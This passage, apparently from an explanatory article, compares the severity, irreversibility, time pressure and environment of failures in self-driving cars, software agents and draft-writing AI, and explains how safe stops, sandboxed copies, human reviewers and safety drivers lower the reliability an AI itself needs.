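| Severity | Deaths, including bystanders | Leaked records or failed services | Wasted time |
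| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | Backups restore some data, but not secrecy | The reviewer rejects the draft |
| Time pressure | Seconds | Minutes or less | Hours or days |
| Environment | Anything may enter the road | Attackers and unexpected inputs | Known files and tests |

More kinds of failure occur in an open environment, and time pressure leaves less chance to catch them. The failures that get through matter more when the harm is severe or irreversible. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that physical AI has no "refresh" button. Marcus warned in 2023 that edge cases would also be a problem for automated doctors and home robots. All four conditions can apply to a home robot, while a program that suggests a diagnosis can leave a doctor time to check it.

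Developers can change some of these features without improving the AI. A car that can stop safely gives remote staff time to help, and an agent that works on a copy of a database can't destroy the original. If a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors in time, the agent itself needs two fewer nines of reliability. A safety driver does the same for a prototype car, so if the company removes the driver, the car itself has to avoid the errors the driver would have caught.
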